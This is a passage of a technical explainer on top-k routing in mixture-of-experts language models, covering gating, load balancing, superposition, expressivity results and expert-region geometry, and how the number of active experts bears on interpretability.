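# Top-k routing in mixture-of-experts models: how the number of active experts affects interpretability

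## What is top-k routing, and why would it matter for interpretability?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few experts run on each piece of input. Top-k routing is the usual rule for choosing them. A small component called the router scores every expert, and the k experts with the highest scores process the input. This design lets a model have far more parameters than it uses at any one time, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls it the dominant choice for scaling large language models.

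Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network in terms people can understand. An ordinary network has few natural divisions, but a mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts, and anyone who can run the model can record which experts process each word. Researchers might therefore try to explain the model by explaining its experts. How well this works may depend on k, because the experts' output for a word in a given layer comes from a single expert when k = 1 and from eight experts jointly when k = 8.

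### From tokens to experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that runs through the network from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. On a university course page, the Bau Lab credits the idea to an Anthropic post on the mathematics of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. Both components add updates to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the sum of the updates. This lets researchers ask how much one component contributed to a prediction.

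The experts are in the feed-forward block. In its simplest form, the block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a list of hidden values, called neurons, passes each value through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. (Recent models typically compute each hidden value as a product of two terms, but this doesn't affect the rest of the discussion.) In an ordinary, or dense, model, the block computes every neuron for every token.

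A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with N experts, each a feed-forward block with its own neurons, and puts a router in front of them. For a token with vector x, the layer works as follows.

1. The router computes a score for every expert. It is usually linear: each expert has a vector of its own, and the score h_i of expert i is the inner product of that vector with x.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one: p_i = exp(h_i) / (exp(h_1) + … + exp(h_N)).
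3. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set S.
4. Each expert in S gets a gating weight g_i, which depends on p_i. All other experts have weight zero, and the layer never computes their outputs.
5. The layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ g_i E_i(x) over the experts in S, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The layer adds y to the residual stream.

Some models use a sigmoid function in step 2, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives one formula that covers both variants. Designers choose the value of k and normally keep it the same in training and in use, as *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) notes. The leading expert is the member of S with the highest score, and the later experts are the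 other members, in descending order of score.

Step 4 can set the weights g_i in two ways. The simpler is g_i = p_i, which *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) uses. The selected weights then sum to less than one, because the unselected experts hold the rest of the probability. The alternative is to renormalise by dividing each selected p_i by the sum of all the selected ones. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the sparsely gated layer, gets the same weights as renormalising by setting every unselected score to minus infinity and then taking the softmax. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves this briefly by showing that the sum over all N experts cancels from the numerator and denominator.

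### Four experts, worked through

Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router gives a token the scores below. The numbers are made up, and the outputs have two coordinates instead of the thousands in a real model.

| Expert | Router score | Softmax probability | Output, if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.30 | (0, 4) |
| B | −0.3 | 0.05 | (−3, 1) |
| C | 2.0 | 0.50 | (2, 0) |
| D | 0.8 | 0.15 | (1, 1) |

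Expert C has the largest weight, 0.50, and A has the next largest, 0.30. With k = 1, the layer runs only C. With k = 2, it runs both, and to renormalise their weights it divides each by their sum, 0.80.

| Setting | Gating weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, before renormalisation | C: 0.50 | (1, 0) |
| k = 1, after renormalisation | C: 1 | (2, 0) |
| k = 2, before renormalisation | C: 0.50, A: 0.30 | (1, 1.2) |
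| k = 2, after renormalisation | C: 0.625, A: 0.375 | (1.25, 1.5) |

Expert A has the smaller gating weight, but its contribution of (0, 1.2) is longer than C's contribution of (1, 0) because its output is longer before weighting. The gating weight is therefore a poor guide to how much an expert contributes. Herbst and colleagues measure an expert's activity by multiplying the length of its output by its gating weight, and they note that the router can select an expert whose output is near zero.

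In the two rows for k = 2, the output points in the same direction, but renormalisation makes it 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as long. This factor varies from token to token. If the router had given all four experts the same score, any two would hold half the probability, and renormalisation would double the output. Renormalisation therefore removes some information about how decisively the router scored the selected experts, leaving only their weights relative to one another.

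Renormalisation also makes C harder to describe on its own. Before renormalisation, C contributes (1, 0) whether or not A is active. After renormalisation, C's contribution drops from (2, 0) to (1.25, 0) when A is also active, and it would drop by a different amount with a different expert in A's place.

At k = 1, renormalisation sets the single weight to one for every token, which, as *BRANCH-MoE* (2026) observes, discards the router's only measure of confidence in its choice. It also stops the router from learning, because a constant weight does not depend on the scores and so no training signal from the prediction error passes back through it. According to Fedus and colleagues, Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a useful signal required more than one active expert. Fedus and colleagues kept the weight at p_i rather than renormalising it, and their models trained well with k =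 1. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) follows the same rule at k = 1. For larger k it takes the softmax after selection, which made little difference with standard experts and gave clearly better results with finer ones.

A model comes to depend on the convention it was trained with. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two openly available models, use weights without renormalisation. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) tested the effect of removing a quarter of OLMoE's experts and rescaling the surviving weights as though the missing experts had never existed. The average score over nine tasks was 4.5 points lower than when the surviving weights were left at their trained scale. An experimenter who deletes an expert to see what it does may therefore also accidentally increase the weights of the others.

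### Load balancing and shared experts

Nothing in the five steps prevents the router from choosing C for every token, and routers left alone do drift that way. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router tended to keep giving large weights to the same few experts, and that the imbalance reinforced itself because those experts trained faster and so were selected more often.

The standard remedy is load balancing, a training pressure that makes experts receive similar numbers of tokens. Fedus and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

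penalty = α · N · (f_1 P_1 + … + f_N P_N)

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to expert i, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their experiments. With four experts and perfectly even routing, the penalty is α. If all tokens go to one expert with full probability, it is 4α. For larger k, designers divide f_i by k so that even routing still gives a penalty of α. The penalty doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so if it is strong enough, an expert that would be ideal for one rare kind of text has to take other tokens as well.

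A shared expert is one that processes every token without any selection. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, use shared experts to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn a copy of it. The shared outputs enter the sum without a gating weight:

y = (sum of shared experts' outputs) + Σ g_i E_i(x)

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes adding shared experts as splitting the layer into a part that is always active and a part that depends on the input. Shared experts do not count towards k. A layer with k = 1 and one shared expert therefore runs two experts on each token, and its output never comes from the selected expert alone.

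### Features, superposition and why experts might help

Interpretability researchers describe what an expert or a neuron represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". They usually model each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the network's vector for a token as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular and that a satisfactory definition is hard to find.

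Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more than 1,000 features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, an effect called interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how two features can share a single number. The first feature pushes the number to +1 and the second pushes it to −1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are present and cancel out. This seldom happens if the features are rare. If each is present independently on 5% of tokens, both are present on one token in 400. The decoder also needs a nonlinear cut-off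 at zero, because a linear readout of the same number can never recover more than half of either feature's variance.

Networks learn such schemes on their own during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

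A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, makes neurons hard to interpret because some of them must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, each represented by its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

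The field uses "monosemantic" loosely. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) defines "more monosemantic" as having less superposition, whether or not features line up with neurons. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls routing monosemantic if a single concept explains which tokens reach an expert.

The main tool for undoing superposition after training is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of numbers and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its decoder reconstructs the original vector from the few that remain, and training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Ideally each entry in the long list stands for one feature, but an autoencoder can split one feature over several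 entries. More worryingly, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Using sparse autoencoders also takes a lot of compute, since each layer needs its own.

Elhage and colleagues argued that we should expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. In a dense model, every neuron uses computation on every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature is mostly wasted, and it is more efficient for several rare features to share one. A mixture-of-experts model can have more neurons for the same computation because only some experts run on each token. For example, German-specific neurons can sit in an expert that does not run on French text. With more neurons available, the model gains less from making features share them.

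They thought the limiting case, in which a model uses computation only for the neurons that fire, was probably too optimistic, because real experts switch on as whole blocks. Every neuron in an active expert uses computation on every token routed to that expert, whether or not the neuron fires. The incentive to pack features together therefore remains within each expert, but over a narrower range of inputs.

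### What it means to interpret an expert

The claim that "this expert is interpretable" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Calling an expert interpretable can be a claim about routing, meaning that one can describe which tokens the router sends to it. For example, one might claim that the router sends legal citations to a particular expert. One can test such a claim by looking at the tokens the expert receives, or by trying to predict from the description whether the router will select the expert.

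It can be a claim that the hidden neurons inside the expert respond to single concepts. Herbst and colleagues test this with sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from the activations of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the expert appears to have a neuron for that concept. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features.

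Or it can be a claim about effect, that what the expert adds to the residual stream changes the model's predictions in a describable way. For instance, one expert in layer 15 of OLMoE is active inside blocks of LaTeX formatting and strongly raises the scores of closing brackets. Researchers can support such claims by translating an expert's output into the tokens it promotes, but intervening on the expert and measuring what changes gives better evidence.

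An expert can have one of these properties without the others. Herbst and colleagues expect an expert with a structural job, such as closing brackets, to receive tokens on any subject, so its routing looks unspecific even though its output is very specific. Conversely, a router could send only legal text to an expert whose neurons each respond to a mix of legal matters. Studies of k differ in which property they measure. Probing studies examine neurons, records of token assignments show routing, and experiments that remove experts measure effect, so a favourable result on one property doesn't establish the other two.

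### Harder, easier or neither?

Does activating more experts per token make the experts harder to understand, easier, or neither? There is a respectable intuition behind each answer.

Activating several experts at once could make each one easier to interpret, because they can divide the work. In *The power of fine-grained experts*, Boix-Adsera and Rigollet (2025) imagine a model that must answer questions on three topics in three languages. With k = 1, it needs nine experts, one for each pairing, such as biology in Korean. With k = 2, it needs only six, three for topics and three for languages, and each has a simpler label than any of the nine. (They call k "granularity", a term that more often refers to how finely a fixed amount of expert capacity is divided.) The example illustrates a theorem about which functions such layers can compute, but it does not show that training produces such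 a neat division. Dai and colleagues make a related argument about model design, that splitting experts into narrower ones and activating more of them can let each hold more focused knowledge.

The argument that a larger k makes interpretation harder starts from the sum in step 5. With k = 1, the selected expert's output, scaled by its weight, is the whole routed update. With larger k, it is one term among several, and its effect may depend on the other selected experts. The number of possible sets of experts grows quickly. Dai and colleagues count 120 when a layer selects 2 of 16 experts, and more than 4.4 billion when it selects 8 of 64. Theory also gets harder. Chaudhari and colleagues caution that their account of how experts come to represent particular features may fail beyond k = 1, where the inputs that reach an expert no longer form a single simple region.

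The case for "neither" is that interpretability may depend on the routing ratio, k divided by N, rather than on k alone. The argument from Elhage and colleagues depends on the share of neurons that run on a given token, and the routing ratio determines that share. A layer that selects 4 of 16 experts and a layer that selects 1 of 4 both have a routing ratio of 25%. If the ratio is what relieves the pressure towards superposition, raising k and N in proportion should leave the experts about as readable as before.

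## Why do most models activate more than one expert, and what else changes with k?

Designers of the first sparsely gated models set k above one so that the router could learn. Designers now do so mainly because several narrow experts predict text better than one wide expert for the same computation. Neither reason has to do with interpretability. But a higher k now usually comes with more experts and narrower ones, so when interpretability researchers compare a model with k = 8 to one with k = 1, the two tend to differ in several ways.

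### From four active experts to one, and back up to eight

Shazeer and colleagues thought the router needed at least two active experts to learn. Their main series of language models had between 4 and 4,096 experts of about a million parameters each, and every model used four experts per input. The model with four experts, which were always active, predicted text about as well as ordinary networks that used the same computation. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. That gain came from raising the total number of experts while k stayed at four, so it does not show that four active experts are better than one.

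*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used at most two active experts per token in a translation model with 600 billion parameters. The router always tried to use the leading expert but used the second only some of the time, with a probability equal to twice its renormalised weight. In the worked example above, where C has a weight of 0.625 and A has 0.375, A would run 75% of the time. When A did not run, C kept its weight of 0.625 rather than going up to one. The rationale was that skipping a second expert with a tiny weight hardly affects the output and frees room for other tokens. Each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens per batch, and a token whose experts were all full passed through the layer unchanged.

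Fedus and colleagues then reduced k to one, mostly for practical reasons. With k = 1, the router does less computation, each expert needs room for at most half as many tokens, and less data has to travel between the chips that hold the experts. They compared k = 1 with k = 2 in models with 128 experts. When experts had no spare room, k = 1 reached a slightly lower loss after 100,000 training steps (1.561 against 1.572). With twice the room, k = 2 was slightly ahead (1.547 against 1.554) but used more computation per token. However, they also cite a 2018 finding by Ramachandran and Le that larger values of k in the lower layers were important in models with many routed layers.

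The return to larger values of k began with Dai and colleagues, who saw two problems in layers with only 8 or 16 experts. Each expert receives very varied tokens, so it has to hold unrelated kinds of knowledge in the same parameters. Several experts also learn the same common knowledge, which is the problem that shared experts address. To reduce the mixing of unrelated knowledge, they proposed cutting each expert into m narrower ones and activating m times as many. The larger k was a by-product, because if every expert is a quarter as wide, the layer has to run four times as many to do the same amount of computation.

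Dai and colleagues made the experts in their 16-billion-parameter model no narrower than a quarter of the standard width because very small experts run inefficiently. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet note that a larger k can also increase routing overhead and the traffic between chips.

### What current models use

The table below gives the settings of some open models. The figures for Llama 4 come from Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, those for DeepSeekMoE 16B from Dai and colleagues, and those for Mixtral and Qwen3 from a survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, and those for Tencent's Hy4, released on 20 November 2026, from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

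| Model | Year | k | N | Routing ratio | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 2 | 8 | 25% | 0 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 2024 | 6 | 64 | 9.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 8 | 256 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 1 | 16 | 6.25% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 1 | 128 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 8 | 128 | 6.25% | 0 |
| Hy4 | 2026 | 8 | 256 | 3.1% | 1 |

The Llama 4 models are the recent exceptions that still route each token to one expert. Each token also passes through a shared expert, so *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists two active experts for Llama 4, each with a width of 8,192. Llama 4's routed layers are therefore poor examples of layers whose output comes from a single expert. The larger Llama 4 model also alternates routed layers with ordinary dense ones.

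Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B-A22B have the same routing ratio, although k is 1 in the first and 8 in the second. Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 have the same k, but Qwen3's ratio is twice as high. Anyone who calls a model "sparser" therefore has to specify whether they mean a smaller k or a lower ratio. The number of experts is also still rising in some model families. *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives 384 for Kimi-K2.

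The routing rule can differ between layers of the same model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps the narrow routed experts and shared experts of its predecessors. In its first few layers, though, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's identity alone. Anyone with the hash function can tell exactly which tokens reach which experts in those layers, but not what the experts do with them.

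### What has to change when k changes

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out that varying the number of experts, their width or the number that run makes mixture-of-experts models hard to study, because active parameters and computation per token change with each configuration. Simple arithmetic shows how far the problem goes. Call the number of neurons that run on a token the active capacity, and the number of neurons in all the routed experts the total capacity. Then:

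active capacity = k × width

total capacity = N × width

routing ratio = k / N = active capacity / total capacity

Suppose a model activates one of its eight experts, each with 4,096 neurons, and we want to know what happens when k rises to four. We could raise k in several ways.

| Design | k | N | Width | Active capacity | Total capacity | Routing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 12.5% |
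| Raise k alone | 4 | 8 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 50% |
| Split each expert into four | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 12.5% |
| Narrow the experts but keep eight | 4 | 8 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 50% |

Raising only k, from 1 to 4, keeps the width and the total capacity the same but quadruples both the active capacity and the routing ratio. The model uses four times as much computation in its experts, and with even load balancing each expert receives half of all tokens instead of an eighth. If the neurons turn out harder to interpret, the cause could be that four experts process each token together or that each expert processes a wider range of tokens.

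Splitting each expert into four leaves the active capacity, total capacity and routing ratio unchanged. Dai and colleagues recommend this change, and it is the cleanest comparison of the three. But it also makes the experts a quarter as wide and four times as numerous. A narrow expert could be easier to describe simply because it has less room for unrelated functions. The number of possible expert sets also rises from 8 to 35,960.

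If k rises from 1 to 4 and each of the eight experts becomes a quarter as wide, active capacity stays the same, but total capacity falls to a quarter and the routing ratio rises to 50%. The model can then store less, which alone may lead it to pack more features into each neuron.

No single experiment can isolate k completely. Active capacity is k times the width of each expert, so raising k must change the width, the active capacity, or both. A designer could keep the width and the routing ratio fixed by using k = 4 and N = 32 with 4,096 neurons in each expert, but the active and total capacities would then both quadruple. Researchers can instead run several comparisons that change different things along with k, and check whether the same effect appears in all of them.

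The router also grows with N, but it is too small to matter much here. In a simple expert with two weight matrices, each neuron has two parameters per dimension of the residual stream, while the router has one parameter per dimension for each expert. The router therefore has about 0.01% as many parameters as the experts at the starting point, and about 0.05% after the split.

A study that compares models with and without shared experts, with equal computation, also changes k slightly. When Dai and colleagues turn one routed expert into a shared one, they lower k by one to keep computation the same. One of their test models went from 8 active experts out of 64 to 7 out of 63, plus a shared one.

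### What the expressivity theorem proves

Boix-Adsera and Rigollet give a theoretical reason for raising k at a fixed routing ratio, based on the number of different sets of experts a layer can select, C(N, k). At a routing ratio of 25%, selecting 1 of 4 experts gives 4 possible sets, 2 of 8 gives 28, 4 of 16 gives 1,820, and 8 of 32 gives more than 10 million.

The theorem compares a fine layer, which selects k of N experts, with a coarse layer, which selects k′ of N′ and has the same active capacity. Suppose the coarse layer has far fewer possible sets, in the sense that

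C(N′, k′) < c · C(N, k)^0.99

where c is a small constant. Then there is some function that a fine layer computes exactly and that no coarse layer of this kind can approximate well. However one chooses the coarse layer's weights, its average squared error stays above a fixed fraction of the average squared length of the output.

The proof is easiest to follow when each expert ignores its input and always returns the same vector. The fine layer then divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each set of experts. In each region it returns a constant vector, the sum of the selected experts' vectors. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet show that suitable routing vectors make at least a ninth of these regions reasonably large, with at least half the average probability. They then choose the experts' vectors so that two sets with few members in common have clearly different sums. The coarse layer also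 returns one constant per region, but it has so few regions that many of them must cover inputs for which the fine layer's outputs are very different. One constant can't be close to all of these outputs.

The version closest to real models uses ReLU experts, whose neurons return zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Here each set of experts reads only certain directions in the input, and the coarse layer fails because within one of its regions it can read only one limited group of directions. This argument needs several assumptions:

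- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or are spread evenly over a ball.
- The router is linear, and the selected experts all have equal weight.
- N is large compared with k, and the width is at least a constant times the logarithm of N.
- The active capacity is at most 99% of the number of dimensions in the token's vector.

The last condition is the most restrictive. Feed-forward blocks in language models usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover many real models. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet leave open the problem of proving a similar result for an active capacity of twice the dimension.

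For DeepSeek-V3, C(256, 8), the number of ways to choose 8 experts from 256, is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Boix-Adsera and Rigollet infer that a layer with k = 1 and the same active capacity would need around 10¹⁴ experts to imitate it, but they call this inference heuristic because they never computed the constant c. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that there is some function the coarse layer cannot imitate, but language may not require functions of that kind.

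The theorem also doesn't deal with training. To test whether training can use the extra expressivity, Boix-Adsera and Rigollet generated random "teacher" layers and trained "student" layers to copy them. When the teacher used 8 of 16 experts, students needed at least 8 active experts to fit it, even when they had 16 times as many parameters in total. This is good evidence that the limit holds for small layers and artificial data. However, the teachers were themselves mixture-of-experts layers, so the test favours students built the same way.

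The expressivity theorem implies very little about interpretability, in either direction. The example with three topics and three languages suggests that a larger k lets experts take on simpler jobs. But in the proof for constant experts, the experts are random vectors, and the layer's expressivity comes entirely from the number of different sums they can form. A layer could therefore gain all the expressivity described in the theorem even if no one could label any of its experts.

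Having more possible sets of experts does not reduce the data a layer needs either. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo, 2026) derives a bound on how far a fitted layer is from the best one available. The main term is the number of parameters in all N experts plus the router, divided by the number of training examples. It does not shrink when k is small, because different inputs activate different experts and there must be enough data to fit all of them. k affects the bound only through an additional term for the complexity of the router's choices. A small k therefore reduces computation, but the bound gives no reason to expect it to reduce the data needed.

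### How accuracy changes with k

Experiments that vary k help explain why designers choose the values they do, but they usually measure accuracy or prediction loss, not whether anyone can explain what an expert does. The value of k that gives the lowest loss may not give the most interpretable experts.

Dai and colleagues trained several models with 2 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. In two models with experts of standard width, raising k from 1 to 2 reduced the loss on a standard collection of text from 1.881 to 1.867 but required almost 50% more computation. A third model used the same computation as the k = 2 model, but its experts were a quarter as wide, and it activated 7 of 63 plus one shared expert. Its loss was 1.808, so dividing the same active capacity more finely, with a shared expert, reduced the loss by a further 0.059, compared with 0.014 from raising k alone.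 Another model with only 3 of 63 narrow experts active, plus the shared one, still outperformed the k = 2 model despite having half its active capacity. In these experiments, the division of experts mattered more than the number of active neurons.

Results on images suggest that activating more experts does not always improve accuracy. Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ERMoE*, tested k = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 in an image classifier with eight experts per layer. Accuracy on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset was highest at k = 2. They argue that using one expert leaves useful capacity unused, while using more than two adds experts that match the input poorly and dilute the output.

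This explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Cheng and colleagues say that the share of weight on marginal experts rises with k, but their formula gives the weight on experts left out of the selection, which can only fall or stay the same as k rises. They also don't state whether they trained a separate model for each k. If they changed k only at test time, a model trained with their default of two would probably do best at two. Their router is also unusual because it scores each expert by comparing the token with its context in a set of directions specific to that expert, so the best k for a language model with a linear router could easily be different.

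Another approach is to vary k only during training. When k is fixed at 8, the eighth-ranked expert learns from a token and the ninth learns nothing, even if their scores are almost identical. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by drawing a new k for every token and layer from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 8. When the range is 6 to 10, the top six experts always take part, the eighth does so about 65% of the time, the ninth about 35% and the tenth about 12%. The average k is still 8, so the expected computation does not change, and the finished model always uses eight experts.

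Chai and colleagues found improvements in all three of their settings:

| Setting | Measure | Fixed k = 8 in training | k from 6 to 10 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning OLMoE | Average score, nine tasks | 30.57 | 31.41 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average score, nine tasks | 56.42 | 58.44 |
| Training a small model from scratch | Average score, eleven tasks | 41.3 | 42.9 |
| Training a small model from scratch | Validation loss | 2.6465 | 2.6085 |

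A narrower range of 7 to 9 and a wider one of 5 to 11 also beat fixed k on average, but by less. Most of the improvement on Qwen3 comes from one reasoning benchmark, where the score rose from 49.29 to 63.29. The average gain on the other eight tasks is about half a point. The lower loss in the model trained from scratch is more convincing because it does not depend on a few benchmarks.

Chai and colleagues compared the router trained with a varying k to the one trained with a fixed k. The top-ranked expert changed more often than the set of selected experts did, so training with a varying k had mostly reordered the same experts. An interpretability method that labels tokens by their top-ranked expert could therefore give different results for two models that select mostly the same experts.

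### Routers that let the number vary by token

Some routers don't use a fixed k. In top-p routing, as Ghosh and colleagues define it, the router selects the smallest number of experts whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the four-expert example, C has a probability of 0.50 and A has 0.30, so with p = 0.7 the layer runs both. If C had a probability of 0.75, the layer would run only C. Researchers can record the number of active experts, which reflects how evenly the router spreads its probability.

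*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each expert its own threshold. A token goes to every expert for which its score is above the threshold, so it may activate several routed experts or none. During training, the method keeps adjusting each threshold so that about one token in 16 passes it. With 16 routed experts, a token therefore activates one on average, plus a shared expert.

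The comparison with fixed routing is fairly well controlled because the baseline also used one routed expert and one shared expert. In a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.687 to 2.620, and Sun and colleagues estimate that fixed routing would need 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. In a smaller model, the loss fell by about 0.05. The method also changes how the model balances its experts, but that is unlikely to explain the gain, because fixed routing in the smaller model performed about equally well with two different balancing methods and with none.

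Sun and colleagues found that the number of active experts was highest for tokens of medium difficulty and fell for the hardest ones. Tokens near the start of a text also activated more experts than later ones. In a passage from a mathematics problem, punctuation, sentence boundaries and numerical results activated more experts than common content words did.

Chai and colleagues object that a varying number of experts is hard to use in practice because it can change how much computation a model needs and does not suit existing serving systems. Some large models vary their computation anyway. According to *MoE Model Sparsity*, a public collection of model configurations, the experts LongCat Flash's router can choose include 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. A smaller version has 128. Even if the router selects the same number of experts for every token, the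 number that perform computation depends on how many of those selected are zero-computation experts. For such a model, k in the configuration file is only an upper limit on the number of experts whose computation a researcher would need to explain.

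## How does a second active expert change what each expert sees and learns?

With k = 1, each expert receives a single region of inputs with a simple shape, and no other routed expert trains on the same token. With k = 2, an expert's region becomes a patchwork that depends on the other experts, and what it learns from a token depends on which other expert is active. Both changes follow mathematically from the routing rule, but how much they matter in real models has to be measured.

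### The shape of an expert's region

Take a linear router without biases, and write w_i for the router vector of expert i, so that its score for input x is w_i · x. With k = 1, expert i receives x when it outscores every other expert:

(w_i − w_j) · x > 0 for every j ≠ i

Chaudhari and colleagues prove that these inputs form a convex cone. A cone contains every positive multiple of each of its members. The region has this property because multiplying x by a positive number s multiplies the left-hand side by s and leaves it positive. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. If x₁ and x₂ both satisfy the inequalities and λ lies between 0 and 1, then

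(w_i − w_j) · (λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λ(w_i − w_j) · x₁ + (1 − λ)(w_i − w_j) · x₂ > 0

so every point between them also goes to expert i.

With k = 2, the router selects a pair of experts when both outscore every other expert, and the inputs that meet this condition form a convex cone. Each expert runs whenever the router selects any pair that includes it, so the inputs it receives form a union of these cones. The union is still a cone, but it is generally not convex. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) give this result for any k above one in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*. They add that the softmax doesn't change these regions, because it preserves the order of the scores.

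With k = 2, the set of inputs an expert runs on may not be convex. Averaging two inputs averages their router scores, so with k = 1, an expert that scores highest at both inputs also scores highest at their midpoint. With k = 2, an expert can run even if one other expert scores higher, and that other expert can differ between the two inputs. Suppose expert D scores 0.3 above it and expert E scores 0.1 below it at one input, and these margins are swapped at the other. The expert ranks second at both inputs, so it runs. At the midpoint, D and E both score 0.1 above it, so it ranks third and doesn't run.

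The same geometry appears in map services that return the k nearest places to a location. *Aggregate Estimations over Location Based Services* (2015) notes that each location lies in exactly k of the resulting regions, and that regions for k above one tend to have many more edges than regions for k = 1. For an expert, each edge adds a condition to a complete description of its inputs.

### Three experts in a plane

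Let experts P, Q and R have router vectors of length one at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. With k = 1, each expert receives the inputs in the 120-degree arc centred on its own vector. With k = 2, each receives the inputs in a 240-degree arc, which covers everything except the arc where it scores lowest. For P, this region runs from −120 to 120 degrees.

| Input | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R | Selected at k = 2 |
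|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length one, at 110 degrees | −0.34 | 0.98 | −0.64 | Q and P |
| Length one, at 250 degrees | −0.34 | −0.64 | 0.98 | R and P |
| Average of the two | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Q and R |

P receives the first two inputs but not their average. Its score is the same in all three rows, so whether it runs depends only on the other experts' scores. That score is negative, so all three inputs point somewhat away from P's router vector. P processes the input at 110 degrees, with a renormalised weight of 0.21, only because R's score for that input is even lower.

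This example exaggerates the effect, because raising k from 1 to 2 with three experts also doubles the routing ratio. With six router vectors spaced 60 degrees apart and k = 2, the ratio would stay at one third and each expert would again receive a convex 120-degree arc. But regions in a plane have limited scope for complicated shapes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the argument about D and E applies wherever three experts compete for two places, even if each expert's region is small.

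A second expert also makes the output change smoothly at some boundaries. With k = 1 and renormalised weights, the output jumps from P's to Q's as the input crosses 60 degrees. With k = 2, both experts run on both sides of 60 degrees, and their weights change smoothly, each equalling one half at the boundary. The jump moves to 120 degrees, where R replaces P as the second expert, with a weight of only 0.18. A log of selected experts therefore changes where the output may change little, and it may not change at all where the leading expert does.

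### Can an expert own a feature?

Chaudhari and colleagues say that an expert "occupies" a feature if the router sends it inputs that contain only that feature. With k = 1, exactly one expert occupies each feature, apart from ties, and the feature's strength makes no difference.

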